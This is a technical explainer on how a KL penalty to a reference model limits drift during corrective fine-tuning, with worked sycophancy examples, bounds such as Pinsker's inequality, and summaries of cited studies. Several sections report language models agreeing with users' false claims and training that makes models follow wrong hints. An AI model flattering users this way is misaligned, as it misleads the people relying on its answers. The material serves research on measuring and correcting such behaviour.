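# What a KL Penalty to a Reference Model Protects During Corrective Fine-Tuning, and What It Misses

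## What is a KL anchor, and what is it asked to do in a correction?

A KL anchor is a training penalty meant to keep a language model close to a frozen earlier version of itself, called the reference model (π_ref). KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The penalty became standard in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains chat assistants by rewarding the answers that people prefer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes it as the most popular way to restrain such training as of 2026.

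Developers also use a KL anchor for corrective fine-tuning, which is further training meant to change one specified behaviour of an existing model and nothing else. The examples or rewards specify the change, but they seldom specify what should stay the same, because that is nearly everything the model can do and nobody can list it all. Developers use the anchor in place of that list. Any change the correction did not aim at, good or bad, counts as collateral drift.

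### A model that agrees with false claims

Suppose a user writes that prenatal vitamins cause birth defects and that pregnancy needs no supplements, and then asks whether pregnant people should take the vitamins that doctors commonly advise. The right answer is yes. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) reproduces an output in which SmolLM, a small model, correctly reasoned that the user's statement was false but still gave the wrong answer. Further training corrected this answer. The paper also prints three cases where the training did not help or made matters worse.

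Researchers call this fault sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) measures it on a set of prompts that each convey a false belief. A response scores 1 if it endorses the belief and 0 if it does not, and a model's sycophancy is its mean score over the prompts and its responses to them. A correction is meant to lower that mean.

A model could reach zero sycophancy by contradicting everybody. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, measured how often models change an answer when someone asserts a different one. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. Opus 5 looks much better by that measure, but it also adopted only 27% of suggestions from credible sources, such as a textbook or a tool result, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. On half of those questions, the model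 had started out wrong and the suggestion was right. The researchers also switched off a tiny set of weights that support sycophancy in open models. Scores on standard benchmarks barely moved, but the models became less responsive to corrections from reliable sources. Reducing sycophancy in the running case therefore risks making the model less willing to accept good corrections, and an ordinary benchmark may not detect the damage.

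### Measuring the distance between two models

A language model reads a prompt x and produces a response y one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole response, π(y | x). For any single prompt, then, the model before the correction and the model after it are two distributions over the same possible responses. KL divergence compares them:

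KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) · ln( P(y) / Q(y) )

The sum is over all responses, and the divergence is in nats because the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two distributions are identical.

The vitamin prompt gives an easy example if we sort all responses into those that agree with the user and those that correct the user. Let the reference model agree 80% of the time and the new model 10%. The reverse KL, averaged over the new model's outputs, is

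KL(new ‖ reference) = 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.8) + 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.2) ≈ 1.15 nats.

The forward KL, averaged over the reference model's outputs, is

KL(reference ‖ new) = 0.8 · ln(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.9) ≈ 1.36 nats.

The gap between the two figures grows quickly if training goes further. When the new model agrees only 1% of the time, the reverse KL is 1.54 nats and the forward KL is 3.19. When it never agrees, the reverse KL stops at 1.61 while the forward KL is infinite. This is because the reverse KL averages over the new model's outputs, so a response that model never produces adds nothing, while the forward KL averages over the reference model's outputs, where the same response weighs heavily. Some writers, including Lambert in places, use "forward" and "reverse" for the distance from an ideal target policy, so the labels need checking from one text to the next. The true divergence can be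 larger than these two-way figures but not smaller, because it also counts changes of wording within each group.

Because logarithms turn products into sums, the divergence over a whole response is the sum of the divergences at its tokens, averaged over texts sampled from the first-named model. An average of 0.001 nats per token therefore adds up to 0.5 nats over a 500-token response. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment with a much larger divergence per token, which aimed for 8 nats over 24-token continuations, or a third of a nat per token. A per-token average also doesn't show which tokens changed. If the first word of the vitamin answer decides between yes and no, nearly all of the 1.15 nats can fall on that word, and the average over a 500-token answer is still only 0.0023 nats.

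### Training the correction, with and without examples

The simplest way to correct the model is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Somebody supplies good responses, for instance a polite explanation that the vitamins are safe, and training raises the probability of each token in them. With an anchor added, training minimises

loss = −Σ ln π(y_t | x, y_<t) + β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where y_t is the next token of the supplied response and y_<t is the part that comes before it. The number β is the KL coefficient. A large β holds the model near the reference, and a small one leaves it freer to fit the examples. The supplied responses may be ones that the model would almost never have produced by itself, and then fitting them can require a large move.

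On-policy training does without supplied responses. The current model generates its own, a scoring rule or a second model assigns each a reward r, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Here training maximises

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

an objective whose exact optimum is a reweighted copy of the reference model. Not everyone writes the coefficient this way up. In Shapira and colleagues' analysis of RLHF the penalty carries 1/β, so that a larger β there means a weaker anchor.

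Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses rewards that a program can check automatically, for example by comparing a yes-or-no answer with an answer key. The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). If the model produces eight answers to the vitamin prompt and two are right, the mean reward is 0.25. GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives each right answer a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. It then adjusts the token probabilities in proportion to these weights. If all eight answers had agreed with the user, every weight would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the prompt.

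*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) compared both approaches to reducing sycophancy on LLaMA2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 models. GRPO and the paper's own reinforcement-learning method clearly outperformed the SFT-based methods.

### What an anchor is not

GRPO and its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), also limit movement with a trust region, which readers often mistake for the anchor. The trust region restrains each update relative to the version of the model that generated the current batch of responses. For every token, the algorithm computes the ratio of the new probability to the one that version assigned. Once the ratio has moved more than a margin ε from 1 in the wanted direction, the token stops contributing to the update. For the next batch, the updated model becomes the point of comparison.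 With ε at 0.2, ten batches that each raise a token's probability to the limit will multiply it by about six, even though no single step exceeds the limit. An anchor stays fixed across batches, so its penalty reflects the model's total distance from the starting point.

Many runs use both a KL penalty and a trust region, as Ziegler and colleagues did. Lambert points out that practitioners often take only one gradient step per batch, so the trust region has no effect and any restraint has to come from the KL penalty.

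KL divergence can also be used only to measure drift, without limiting it. Anyone with both models can compute it after training, even for a run that had no penalty. β does not determine how far the model moves from the reference, so a paper that reports only β leaves out that distance. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences. For some experiments they therefore adjusted β during training, raising it when the divergence was above a target and lowering it when below, by at most 2% per step.

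### Which prompts the penalty covers

KL divergence compares responses to a given prompt, so someone has to choose the prompts. The anchor prompts are the ones on which training computes the penalty, and the correction prompts are the ones that carry the examples or rewards. The two sets are often the same. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) tested the penalty as a safeguard during SFT and computed it on the same data they were training on.

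Because of that choice, the penalty on the vitamin prompt is 1.15 nats for exactly the change that the developer wants. Kaczér and colleagues describe the term as "agnostic to the type of behavior change", so it penalizes the correction and the drift alike. It does not directly penalize changes on prompts outside the set, such as a request for a recipe or a message in which the user is right and the model wrong. If the model's behavior on those prompts stays the same, it is because the restraint on prompts in the set carried over to them.

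*Learning without Forgetting* (Li and Hoiem, 2016) gave early evidence, from image classification, on how well anchoring a network on new data preserves its performance on an old task. Li and Hoiem wanted to teach a network a new task without access to the old task's data. They ran the new task's images through the original network, recorded its outputs for the old task, and trained the updated network to reproduce them while it learned the new labels. Their matching loss was a cross-entropy, which differs from forward KL only by a constant, so it was effectively a KL anchor. Matching outputs worked better than holding the network's weights near their old values. They reasoned that many small changes in the weights can add up to a large change in what the network does.

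The protection depended on the images. The table shows the accuracy lost on the old task, in percentage points. Joint training is the ideal case, in which the old data are still available.

| Old task → new task | Plain fine-tuning | Output matching on new images | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (ImageNet) → similar objects (VOC) | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Scenes (Places365) → bird species (CUB) | 8.4 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
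| Objects (ImageNet) → handwritten digits (MNIST) | 10.1 | 7.3 | 0.1 |

Matching outputs on images of digits prevented less than a third of the loss from fine-tuning, although joint training avoided almost all of it. Li and Hoiem suggested keeping a separate set of unlabelled images to represent the old tasks. For a KL anchor, this means choosing the anchor prompts separately from the correction prompts.

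### How the penalty reached language models

Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, applied the idea to models that generate sequences. Their network composed melodies that wandered. Rewarding it for obeying rules of music theory would improve the melodies, but reinforcement learning alone would overwrite what it had learned from real music. So they kept a fixed copy of the original network and subtracted from the reward the KL divergence from that copy, expressed token by token. They aimed to use rewards to "correct certain properties of the generated data" while keeping the rest, which is very close to corrective fine-tuning. They also distinguished their method from earlier ones that measured divergence from the policy at the previous iteration.

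Ziegler and colleagues took the penalty from this line of work into RLHF, applying it to GPT-2. Their reasons for using it were somewhat different. It kept the outputs varied and kept the model within the range where the learned reward could still be trusted. In their experiments on writing style, where people judged only the style, it also kept the text coherent and on topic. None of these reasons concerns abilities unrelated to the task. Using the penalty to protect everything else a model does goes back to the work on melodies and image classifiers, and the penalty's success in RLHF is not by itself evidence that it does this well.

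### What "protected" could mean

After correcting the vitamin answer, a developer may want to know whether the model still answers ordinary requests about as accurately and usefully as before. The penalty comes closest to measuring this average behaviour, because KL divergence is itself an average over responses. Rare behaviour is harder to capture, because a dangerous answer that the old model gave once in ten thousand attempts has almost no weight in that average, though it may be what the developer cares about most. Behaviour on prompts outside the anchor set, including those where a reliable source corrects the model, depends on the carry-over that failed for the handwritten digits.

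Protection could also refer to the model's internal features, the patterns of activity that correspond to concepts such as refusal or sycophancy. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, tracked both these features and behaviour while training models on mathematics and coding. Features and behaviour tended to move together over whole runs. But during plain SFT, some behaviours, including sycophancy, shifted early and then partly recovered, while the internal distance from the original model kept growing. A model whose answers have mostly returned to normal may therefore still differ internally from the original.

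## What does the ideal KL-penalized correction keep, and what does it move?

The optimum of the on-policy objective, average reward minus β times the reverse KL, has an exact formula. The formula shows what the correction would keep and what it would change if training worked perfectly.

### The formula for the optimum

Take one prompt x and let the probability of each response vary freely, as long as the probabilities sum to one. The optimum is

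π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's responses. Each response keeps its reference probability, multiplied by a factor that depends only on its reward, and dividing by Z makes the total come to one again.

The proof takes two lines. Rearranging the formula gives r = β ln(π*/π_ref) + β ln Z. Putting that in place of the reward turns the objective for any model π into

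average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β ln Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term on the right is the same for every π. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the only optimum. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, uses this identity to argue that an anchored run is best understood as training toward one particular distribution. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and to work in control theory by Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007), and notes that research on fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it.

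What the optimum preserves becomes clear from the ratio between two responses to the same prompt:

π*(y)/π*(y′) = π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′) · exp( (r(y) − r(y′))/β ).

If the two responses earn the same reward, the exponential is 1 and their relative odds don't change, whatever the value of β. If all responses to a prompt earn the same reward, their probabilities don't change either. A response with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability, so the ideal correction only reweights responses the model could already produce.

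Many corrections use a reward of 1 for a good response and 0 for a bad one. The ideal correction then keeps the relative probabilities of responses within each group and multiplies the odds of a good response by exp(1/β).

### A correction that cools the tone

Suppose a model answering the vitamin prompt gives in to the user 40% of the time, and that we also sort its responses by tone. The reward is 1 for correcting the user and 0 for giving in, and β is 0.5. We multiply the reference probability of each correcting response by e², or about 7.39, and that of each response that gives in by 1. Dividing the results by their total, 4.83, gives the middle column of the table. The last column is the closest distribution to the reference, measured by reverse KL, that always corrects the user.

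| | Reference | Ideal correction, β = 0.5 | Closest perfect correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives in, warm | 30% | 6.2% | 0% |
| Gives in, curt | 10% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Corrects, warm | 20% | 30.6% | 33.3% |
| Corrects, curt | 40% | 61.1% | 66.7% |
| All correcting responses | 60% | 91.7% | 100% |
| All warm responses | 50% | 36.8% | 33.3% |
| KL from the reference | 0 | 0.26 nats | 0.51 nats |

Warm responses fell from 50% to 36.8% even though the reward did not depend on tone. In the reference model, three quarters of the responses that give in are warm, but only a third of the corrections are. Each percentage point of probability that moves from giving in to correcting therefore lowers the share of warm responses by 0.42 percentage points. β determines how much probability moves but does not change this rate.

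Weakening the KL penalty doesn't help. Dymetman shows that as β shrinks towards zero, the optimum approaches the reference model with its bad responses deleted. This limit is the last column of the table, where warmth is one third. No always-correct distribution has a smaller reverse KL from the reference, and the divergence equals minus the log of the reference model's success rate, here −ln 0.6 = 0.51 nats.

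A perfect correction can leave warmth at 50%. It gives half its probability to warm corrections and half to curt ones, keeps the old proportions within each kind, and lies 0.57 nats from the reference. That is 0.06 nats further than the colder model, so it scores lower on the objective. A person who cares about tone might well prefer it, but neither the reward nor the penalty reflects that preference.

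### The covariance rule

The same reasoning applies to any trait that can be scored on a response, such as length, confidence or agreement with the user. Call the score f. Under the optimum, the mean of f is the reference model's average of f · exp(r/β), divided by Z. An average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, so

change in the mean of f = Cov( f, exp(r/β) ) / Z,

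with the covariance taken over the reference model's responses to the prompt. When β is large, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β and Z is close to 1, which gives a simpler rule:

change in the mean of f ≈ Cov( f, r ) / β.

Shapira and colleagues prove both versions and use them to explain why RLHF can make models more sycophantic. Training strengthens traits that correlate with high reward and weakens traits that correlate with low reward, whether or not anyone wanted those changes.

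For warmth, the covariance is 0.20 − 0.50 × 0.60 = −0.10. With β at 5, the simple rule gives a fall of 2 percentage points, and the exact fall is 1.95. With β at 0.5, it gives a fall of 20 points, but the exact fall is 13.2, so the rule is accurate only for gentle corrections. When rewards are 0 or 1, there is an exact rule that is just as easy to use. The change in a trait equals the change in the success rate times the gap in that trait between the reference model's good and bad responses. With β at 0.5, that is 31.7 points × (1/3 − 3/4) = −13.2 points.

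A developer can therefore estimate some side effects before training by sampling responses from the reference model and scoring each one for reward and for the trait. Shapira and colleagues tested whether such estimates predict the right direction. For each prompt containing a false belief, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts, which is a fault in the reward. They then drew N responses from a model and kept the one with the highest score, a way of optimising for reward that obeys a similar covariance formula. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. The test confirmed the direction of the drift but not its size, and it selected among finished responses, whereas a correction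 would use KL-penalized training.

A developer who has identified an unwanted trait can also change the reward to keep that trait from increasing. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that does this, and prove that the resulting distribution is the closest in KL to the original optimum among those where the trait doesn't increase. In the vitamin example, their formula gives a penalty of 0.27 on each curt response. Warmth then stays at 50%, and the model corrects the user 89.9% of the time, compared with 91.7% without the penalty. This model and the colder one are both 0.26 nats from the reference, so the divergence doesn't distinguish them. The method needs a reliable detector for the trait, and Shapira and colleagues don't test whether it helps in practice. It also requires the developer to think of tone beforehand, which the anchor was meant to make unnecessary.

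### When safety should stay the same

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, apply this mathematics to safety. They ask what RLVR on mathematics and code does to the share of responses that are safe. In their model, a response follows one of a set of "token paths", and each path has a fixed chance of being correct and a fixed chance of being safe. They state that the change in average safety is at most

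|Cov( safety, exp(success/β) )| / Z.

The proof in fact shows that the change in average safety equals this amount. If success and safety are statistically independent across the reference model's paths, their covariance is zero and average safety doesn't change, no matter how weak the KL penalty is.

Cho and colleagues show that, even without independence, a trait can change by at most the square root of the chi-squared divergence. That divergence is the sum of π*²/π_ref over all responses, minus 1. This worst-case limit can be very loose. In the vitamin example, it allows any trait to shift by up to 65 percentage points, while warmth shifts by 13. The exact rule for 0-or-1 rewards caps every shift at 31.7 points, since the gap in a trait between good and bad responses cannot exceed 1.

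Cho and colleagues tested the theory by comparing six RLVR models and two SFT models with the models they started from, on five sets of harmful prompts. After RLVR, the average harmfulness score fell by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 4, and the share of harmful responses fell by 3.2 percentage points. After SFT, the score rose by 0.83 and the share by almost 25 percentage points.

The results differ by starting model, which the averages don't show. The table gives the share of harmful responses on BeaverTails, which supplied 1,000 of the roughly 1,400 test prompts.

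| Starting model | Training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLVR, maths | 26.1% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, maths | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, code | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR, maths | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, maths (GRPO) | 62.6% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, maths (REINFORCE++) | 62.6% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (OpenThinker) | 9.9% | 27.5% |
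| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (s1.1) | 9.9% | 50.3% |

The improvement comes from a specialised maths model that initially gave harmful responses most of the time. The share of harmful responses to these prompts rose in all four runs that started from a general-purpose model. Three of the increases are small enough to be noise, but the 32B model's rise of almost 6 points is several times its standard error.

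SFT still did much more damage than RLVR, but the SFT models had also learned much more. On AIME24, a set of hard competition problems, the 32B starting model scored 13.3%, its RLVR version 16.7%, and the two SFT versions 60.0% and 53.3%. A model that has barely changed in mathematics has had less opportunity to change elsewhere, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

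The experiments also don't isolate the effect of the KL penalty, because none of them compares a run with the penalty to the same run without it. In the runs that Cho and colleagues trained themselves, β was 0.0001 for the 7B models and 0.001 for the 32B model. At those values exp(1/β) is so large that the ideal optimum is practically the model that always answers correctly. The formula therefore gives little reason to credit the penalty for the low harmful share in these runs.

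The theorem also doesn't address what the benchmarks measure, which is how training on one kind of prompt affects responses to another. The training prompts were mathematics problems, for which independence holds almost trivially because hardly any answer to an arithmetic question is unsafe. Training didn't include the harmful prompts. If the objective had covered them, no response to them would have earned a mathematics reward, so the optimum on those prompts would have been the reference model.

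### Independence outside maths and code

Independence is a much less natural assumption for corrections of behaviour. A reward for contradicting a mistaken user concerns how the model treats people, so it probably correlates with warmth, confidence, hedging and deference in the reference model's responses. The vitamin example assumes a clear correlation, which causes the drift even though the reward is correct.

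Independence can fail in mathematics too. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with a GRPO-style method on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a hint that someone else had suggested one of the four options. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct, and the researchers varied how often the hints were right, from 10% to 90% of the time. After 100 updates, models trained with hints that were right at least half the time had become extremely sycophantic, following almost every wrong hint on separate test questions.

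The covariance rule helps to explain the result. On a prompt with a right hint, following it earns the reward and ignoring it earns nothing. On a prompt with a wrong hint, following it earns nothing, and ignoring it earns the reward only if the model then does the sum correctly. Suppose that the model follows right and wrong hints equally often, that a share h of the hints are right, and that the model is correct with probability s when it ignores a wrong one. The average covariance between following the hint and earning the reward is then proportional to

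h − (1 − h) · s.

This is positive whenever h is above 1/2, even for a model that never makes an arithmetic mistake. The threshold is lower for a weak model. If the model only guesses among the remaining options, s = 1/3, and this is positive whenever hints are right more than 1/4 of the time.

Soubki and colleagues also checked a version of the covariance rule that doesn't assume an ideal optimum. At each update, the change in a trait's average equals the covariance between the trait and each response's ratio of new to old probability. This is the Price equation, which biologists use for traits that spread because they correlate with fitness. The researchers call the equivalent in training "trait hitchhiking". The sum of these covariances over the updates closely matched the measured rise in sycophancy. Calculating them requires the probabilities after each update, so researchers can use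 the equation to track drift during training but not to forecast it from the reference model alone.

### The anchor also holds on to the fault

The ideal correction with β at 0.5 still gives in to the user 8.3% of the time. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that some of the fault always remains when the penalty covers the whole distribution of responses. The paper starts by splitting the forward KL into three parts. If q is the reference model's success rate,

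KL(π_ref ‖ π) = (divergence between the two models' success rates) + q · (divergence among correct responses) + (1 − q) · (divergence among incorrect responses).

The reverse KL splits the same way, weighted by the new model's success rate. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves matching formulas for a model whose old and new behaviours don't overlap.

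Only the middle part protects good responses. The first part pulls the success rate back towards its old value, which works against the correction, and the third preserves the old mix of wrong answers. With a reverse-KL penalty, the best success rate comes, as before, from multiplying the odds by exp(1/β), which gives 91.7% in the running case. With a forward-KL penalty and the same β, it is 85.2%. Both rates stay below 100% for any β above zero.

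The correction leaves the most errors where the model was worst at the start. With β at 0.5, a model that initially corrects the user 20% of the time ends up doing so 65% of the time, while one that starts at 1% reaches 7%. A single β therefore produces a thorough correction on some prompts and hardly any on others. Dymetman suggests choosing a target success rate and calculating β from it. Reaching 90% requires a β of 0.45 if the reference model succeeds half the time and 0.23 if it succeeds a tenth of the time.

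*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* proposes Correctness-Conditioned KL (CoKL), which keeps the middle part of the divergence and drops the other two. Its ideal optimum is always correct and preserves the reference model's mix of correct responses. In the vitamin example, this is again the last column of the table, where the model never gives in and only a third of its responses are warm. CoKL removes the remaining fault but not the drift in tone, because it preserves the way the reference model made corrections, which was mostly curt.

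In a small simulated task with 12 correct actions out of 200, the researchers compared methods at a success rate of about 96%. CoKL kept more of the correct actions in use than the other penalties. In a larger test, they trained Qwen3 language models on mathematics and then on general chat. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks, followed by a reward model's chat score, which has no natural scale.

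| | 0.6B: maths / chat | 1.7B: maths / chat | 4B: maths / chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before chat training | 45.9 / −12.9 | 58.6 / −8.9 | 69.8 / −5.1 |
| No KL penalty | 4.1 / 74.0 | 35.0 / 37.5 | 56.0 / 49.1 |
| Full reverse KL | 34.4 / 61.1 | 41.2 / 38.3 | 23.6 / 37.3 |
| Full forward KL | 35.8 / 67.6 | 52.1 / 36.6 | 62.3 / 50.0 |
| CoKL | 36.4 / 74.4 | 52.5 / 38.1 | 62.2 / 51.3 |

Training the smallest model on chat without a penalty nearly wiped out its mathematical ability, and CoKL preserved most of it without lowering the chat score. CoKL's advantage over an ordinary forward-KL penalty was smaller, with mathematics scores within a point of each other at every model size and a chat lead of about 7 points for the smallest model and less than 2 for the others. The reverse-KL penalty left the 4B model worse at mathematics than no penalty did, possibly because the researchers had chosen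 the penalty's coefficient using the 1.7B model.

The theorem about the remaining fault assumes that the reward and the penalty apply to the same prompts, so these experiments don't test it. Here the reward applied to chat prompts and the penalty to up to 512 stored mathematics prompts, which meant that no version of the penalty directly opposed the change in chat behaviour. The results are better evidence for anchoring on examples of the old task than for CoKL's particular choice of what to penalize.

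### One prompt at a time

The formula for the optimum sets the probabilities for each prompt separately, as if the model could change its responses to one prompt without affecting the others. But a network uses the same weights for every prompt. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan show that, in their simplest case, old behaviour that is already right stays unchanged while the new behaviour trains, but only if the two have separate parameters.

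The arithmetic hints show that the formula can fail badly when prompts share weights. When a hint is wrong, following it earns no reward, so the ideal correction makes following it less likely. But the trained models followed wrong hints almost every time. Following hints had earned reward when the hints were right, and a small model that can't reliably do the sum has little basis for telling right hints from wrong ones.

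In practice, training can fail to preserve the relative odds of equally rewarded responses. Dymetman built a toy model that writes three-token sequences, with a reward for any sequence whose first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 possible sequences qualify, and the ideal correction keeps their relative odds. But each token in this model depends only on the one before it, so the model can't directly match the last token to the first. With β at 0.2, training put 97% of the probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token. With β at 0.1, it put 97% on one sequence. A less restricted model, which could represent the ideal optimum, also collapsed under gradient descent when β was small. In the formula, lowering β removes what remains of the fault without reducing the variety of good responses, but in these runs it greatly reduced that variety.

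## How much change can a small KL divergence hide?

Real training seldom reaches the ideal optimum, so a developer can't use the formula to work out what a finished correction did. But the developer can measure the KL divergence between the corrected model and the reference model, and information theory then gives an upper limit on how much behaviour can have changed, whatever the training method. A model 0.1 nats from its reference may have changed harmlessly or in the worst way the limit allows, and the developer can't tell which from the KL divergence alone.

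### From nats to percentage points

Take any yes-or-no property of a response, such as agreeing with the user or refusing to answer. The reference model shows it at one rate and the corrected model at another. The total variation distance (TV) between the models is the largest such gap over all possible properties, including ones nobody has thought to test. Pinsker's inequality limits it:

TV ≤ √(KL/2).

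The limit holds for reverse and forward KL alike. At 0.02 nats no behaviour's rate can have moved by more than 10 percentage points, and at 0.5 nats none by more than 50. At 2 nats the right-hand side reaches 1, and the inequality allows any change at all. The Bretagnolle-Huber inequality, which *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) recommends for that range, never quite reaches 1:

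TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL)).

According to *On f-Divergences* (2018), Pinsker's limit is tighter than Bretagnolle-Huber's up to 1.594 nats and looser beyond that. Both are convenient approximations to an exact maximum, which a numerical search over pairs of rates can find.

| KL divergence | Pinsker | Bretagnolle-Huber | Exact maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 nats | 10 points | 14 points | 10 points |
| 0.1 nats | 22 points | 31 points | 22 points |
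| 0.5 nats | 50 points | 63 points | 49 points |
| 1 nat | 71 points | 80 points | 66 points |
| 2 nats | no limit | 93 points | 86 points |
| 5 nats | no limit | 99.7 points | 99.3 points |

At 0.001 nats per token, a 500-token response accumulates 0.5 nats, which is enough for a behaviour to go from 33% of responses to 81%. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) warns that some authors leave out a factor of one half when defining total variation, so figures from different papers may not be comparable without checking the definitions.

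*Retroactive Advantage Correction* (2026) combined Pinsker's inequality with a slightly looser form of Bretagnolle-Huber and tested the resulting limit in a small simulated decision problem. The limit always held, but at small divergences it was about ten times as large as the actual change. The changes in the vitamin example come much closer to the limit. The ideal correction with β at 0.5 lies 0.26 nats from the reference, where Pinsker's inequality allows a change of up to 36 points. Correcting responses rose by 31.7 points, and warmth fell by 13 points, about a third of the limit.

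### Behaviours that start out rare

Percentage points are too coarse a measure for a dangerous answer that the reference model gives once in a thousand attempts. At 0.1 nats Pinsker's inequality would let it rise by 22 points. A tighter limit comes from the data-processing inequality, which states that sorting responses into groups can never increase the divergence between two models. Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, prove a version that covers any score between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no behaviour with rate q in the reference model and rate p in the new one, it gives

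p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ KL(new ‖ reference).

For forward KL, p and q swap places on the left. No formula gives p directly, but a computer can easily solve for it. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) notes that the resulting bound is much tighter than Pinsker's for small rates. The table shows the highest rate a behaviour can reach at a divergence of 0.1 nats.

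| Rate in the reference model | Highest rate if reverse KL is 0.1 | Highest rate if forward KL is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25.7% | 28.2% |
| 1% | 8.1% | 12.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.7% | 10.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.3% | 9.6% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.2% | 9.5% |

Under forward KL, the starting rate of a rare behaviour hardly matters once it is low. The behaviour almost never appears in the reference model's responses, so its growth raises the KL only by lowering the probability of other responses. If its rate rises to p, the KL is about −ln(1 − p).

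Reverse KL does make rare behaviours more expensive to produce, but only in proportion to a logarithm. Gerchinovitz and colleagues derive a rougher limit that shows this without any numerical work:

p ≤ (KL + ln 2) / ln(1/q).

If a behaviour is a thousand times rarer in the reference model, the denominator grows by only 6.9, so a one-in-a-million behaviour can still reach 1.2%, about 12,000 times its rate in the reference model.

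A correction can also remove a rare but wanted behaviour. Suppose the reference model adds a warning to seek urgent care in 0.5% of its answers to some medical question, and the corrected model never does. The reverse KL can be as low as −ln(0.995), or 0.005 nats, while the forward KL is infinite. In practice, a language model rarely gives any response a probability of exactly zero, so the forward KL is usually finite. If the corrected model gives the warning in one answer in a million, the forward KL is 0.038 nats, more than seven times the reverse KL.

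All these limits assume the worst case, in which the whole divergence comes from a single behaviour. At the vitamin example's distance of 0.26 nats, a behaviour with a rate of 1 in 1,000 could in principle reach 7.7%. The ideal correction in that example would raise it to at most 0.153%, about a fiftieth as much, because it multiplies the probability of each correcting response by 1.53 and reduces all the others. Actual training can depart from the ideal, so the true figure could lie anywhere between the two.

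The same arithmetic applies to a single token. In *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) consider a token whose probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.001. The ratio of new to old probability is 100, far outside PPO's usual clipping range, but the change adds only 0.0036 nats of reverse KL at that position. A token that falls from 0.99 to 0.80 has an unremarkable ratio of about 0.81 but adds 0.43 nats. Yao and colleagues conclude that clipping restricts rare tokens too much, because models often explore new solutions through them. Someone worried about rare failures might prefer the stricter treatment, because if the rare token opens a dangerous answer, that answer may now be a hundred times as common.

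### Change concentrated on a few prompts

Training averages the penalty over prompts, so an average of 0.1 nats can mean that the model's output distribution is unchanged on 99 prompts out of 100 and has moved by 10 nats on the remaining one.

Under reverse KL, making a response certain gives a divergence of −ln q, where q is the response's probability under the reference model. Ten nats is enough for the new model to always give a response that the reference model gave once in 20,000 attempts. Under forward KL, 10 nats allows the new model to give a response 99.995% of the time, however rare it was before. If only one prompt in a thousand is affected, an average of 0.1 nats allows 100 nats on each affected prompt. Under reverse KL, that is enough for the model to always recite a fixed 50-token passage, even if the reference model gave each token a probability of only one in seven.

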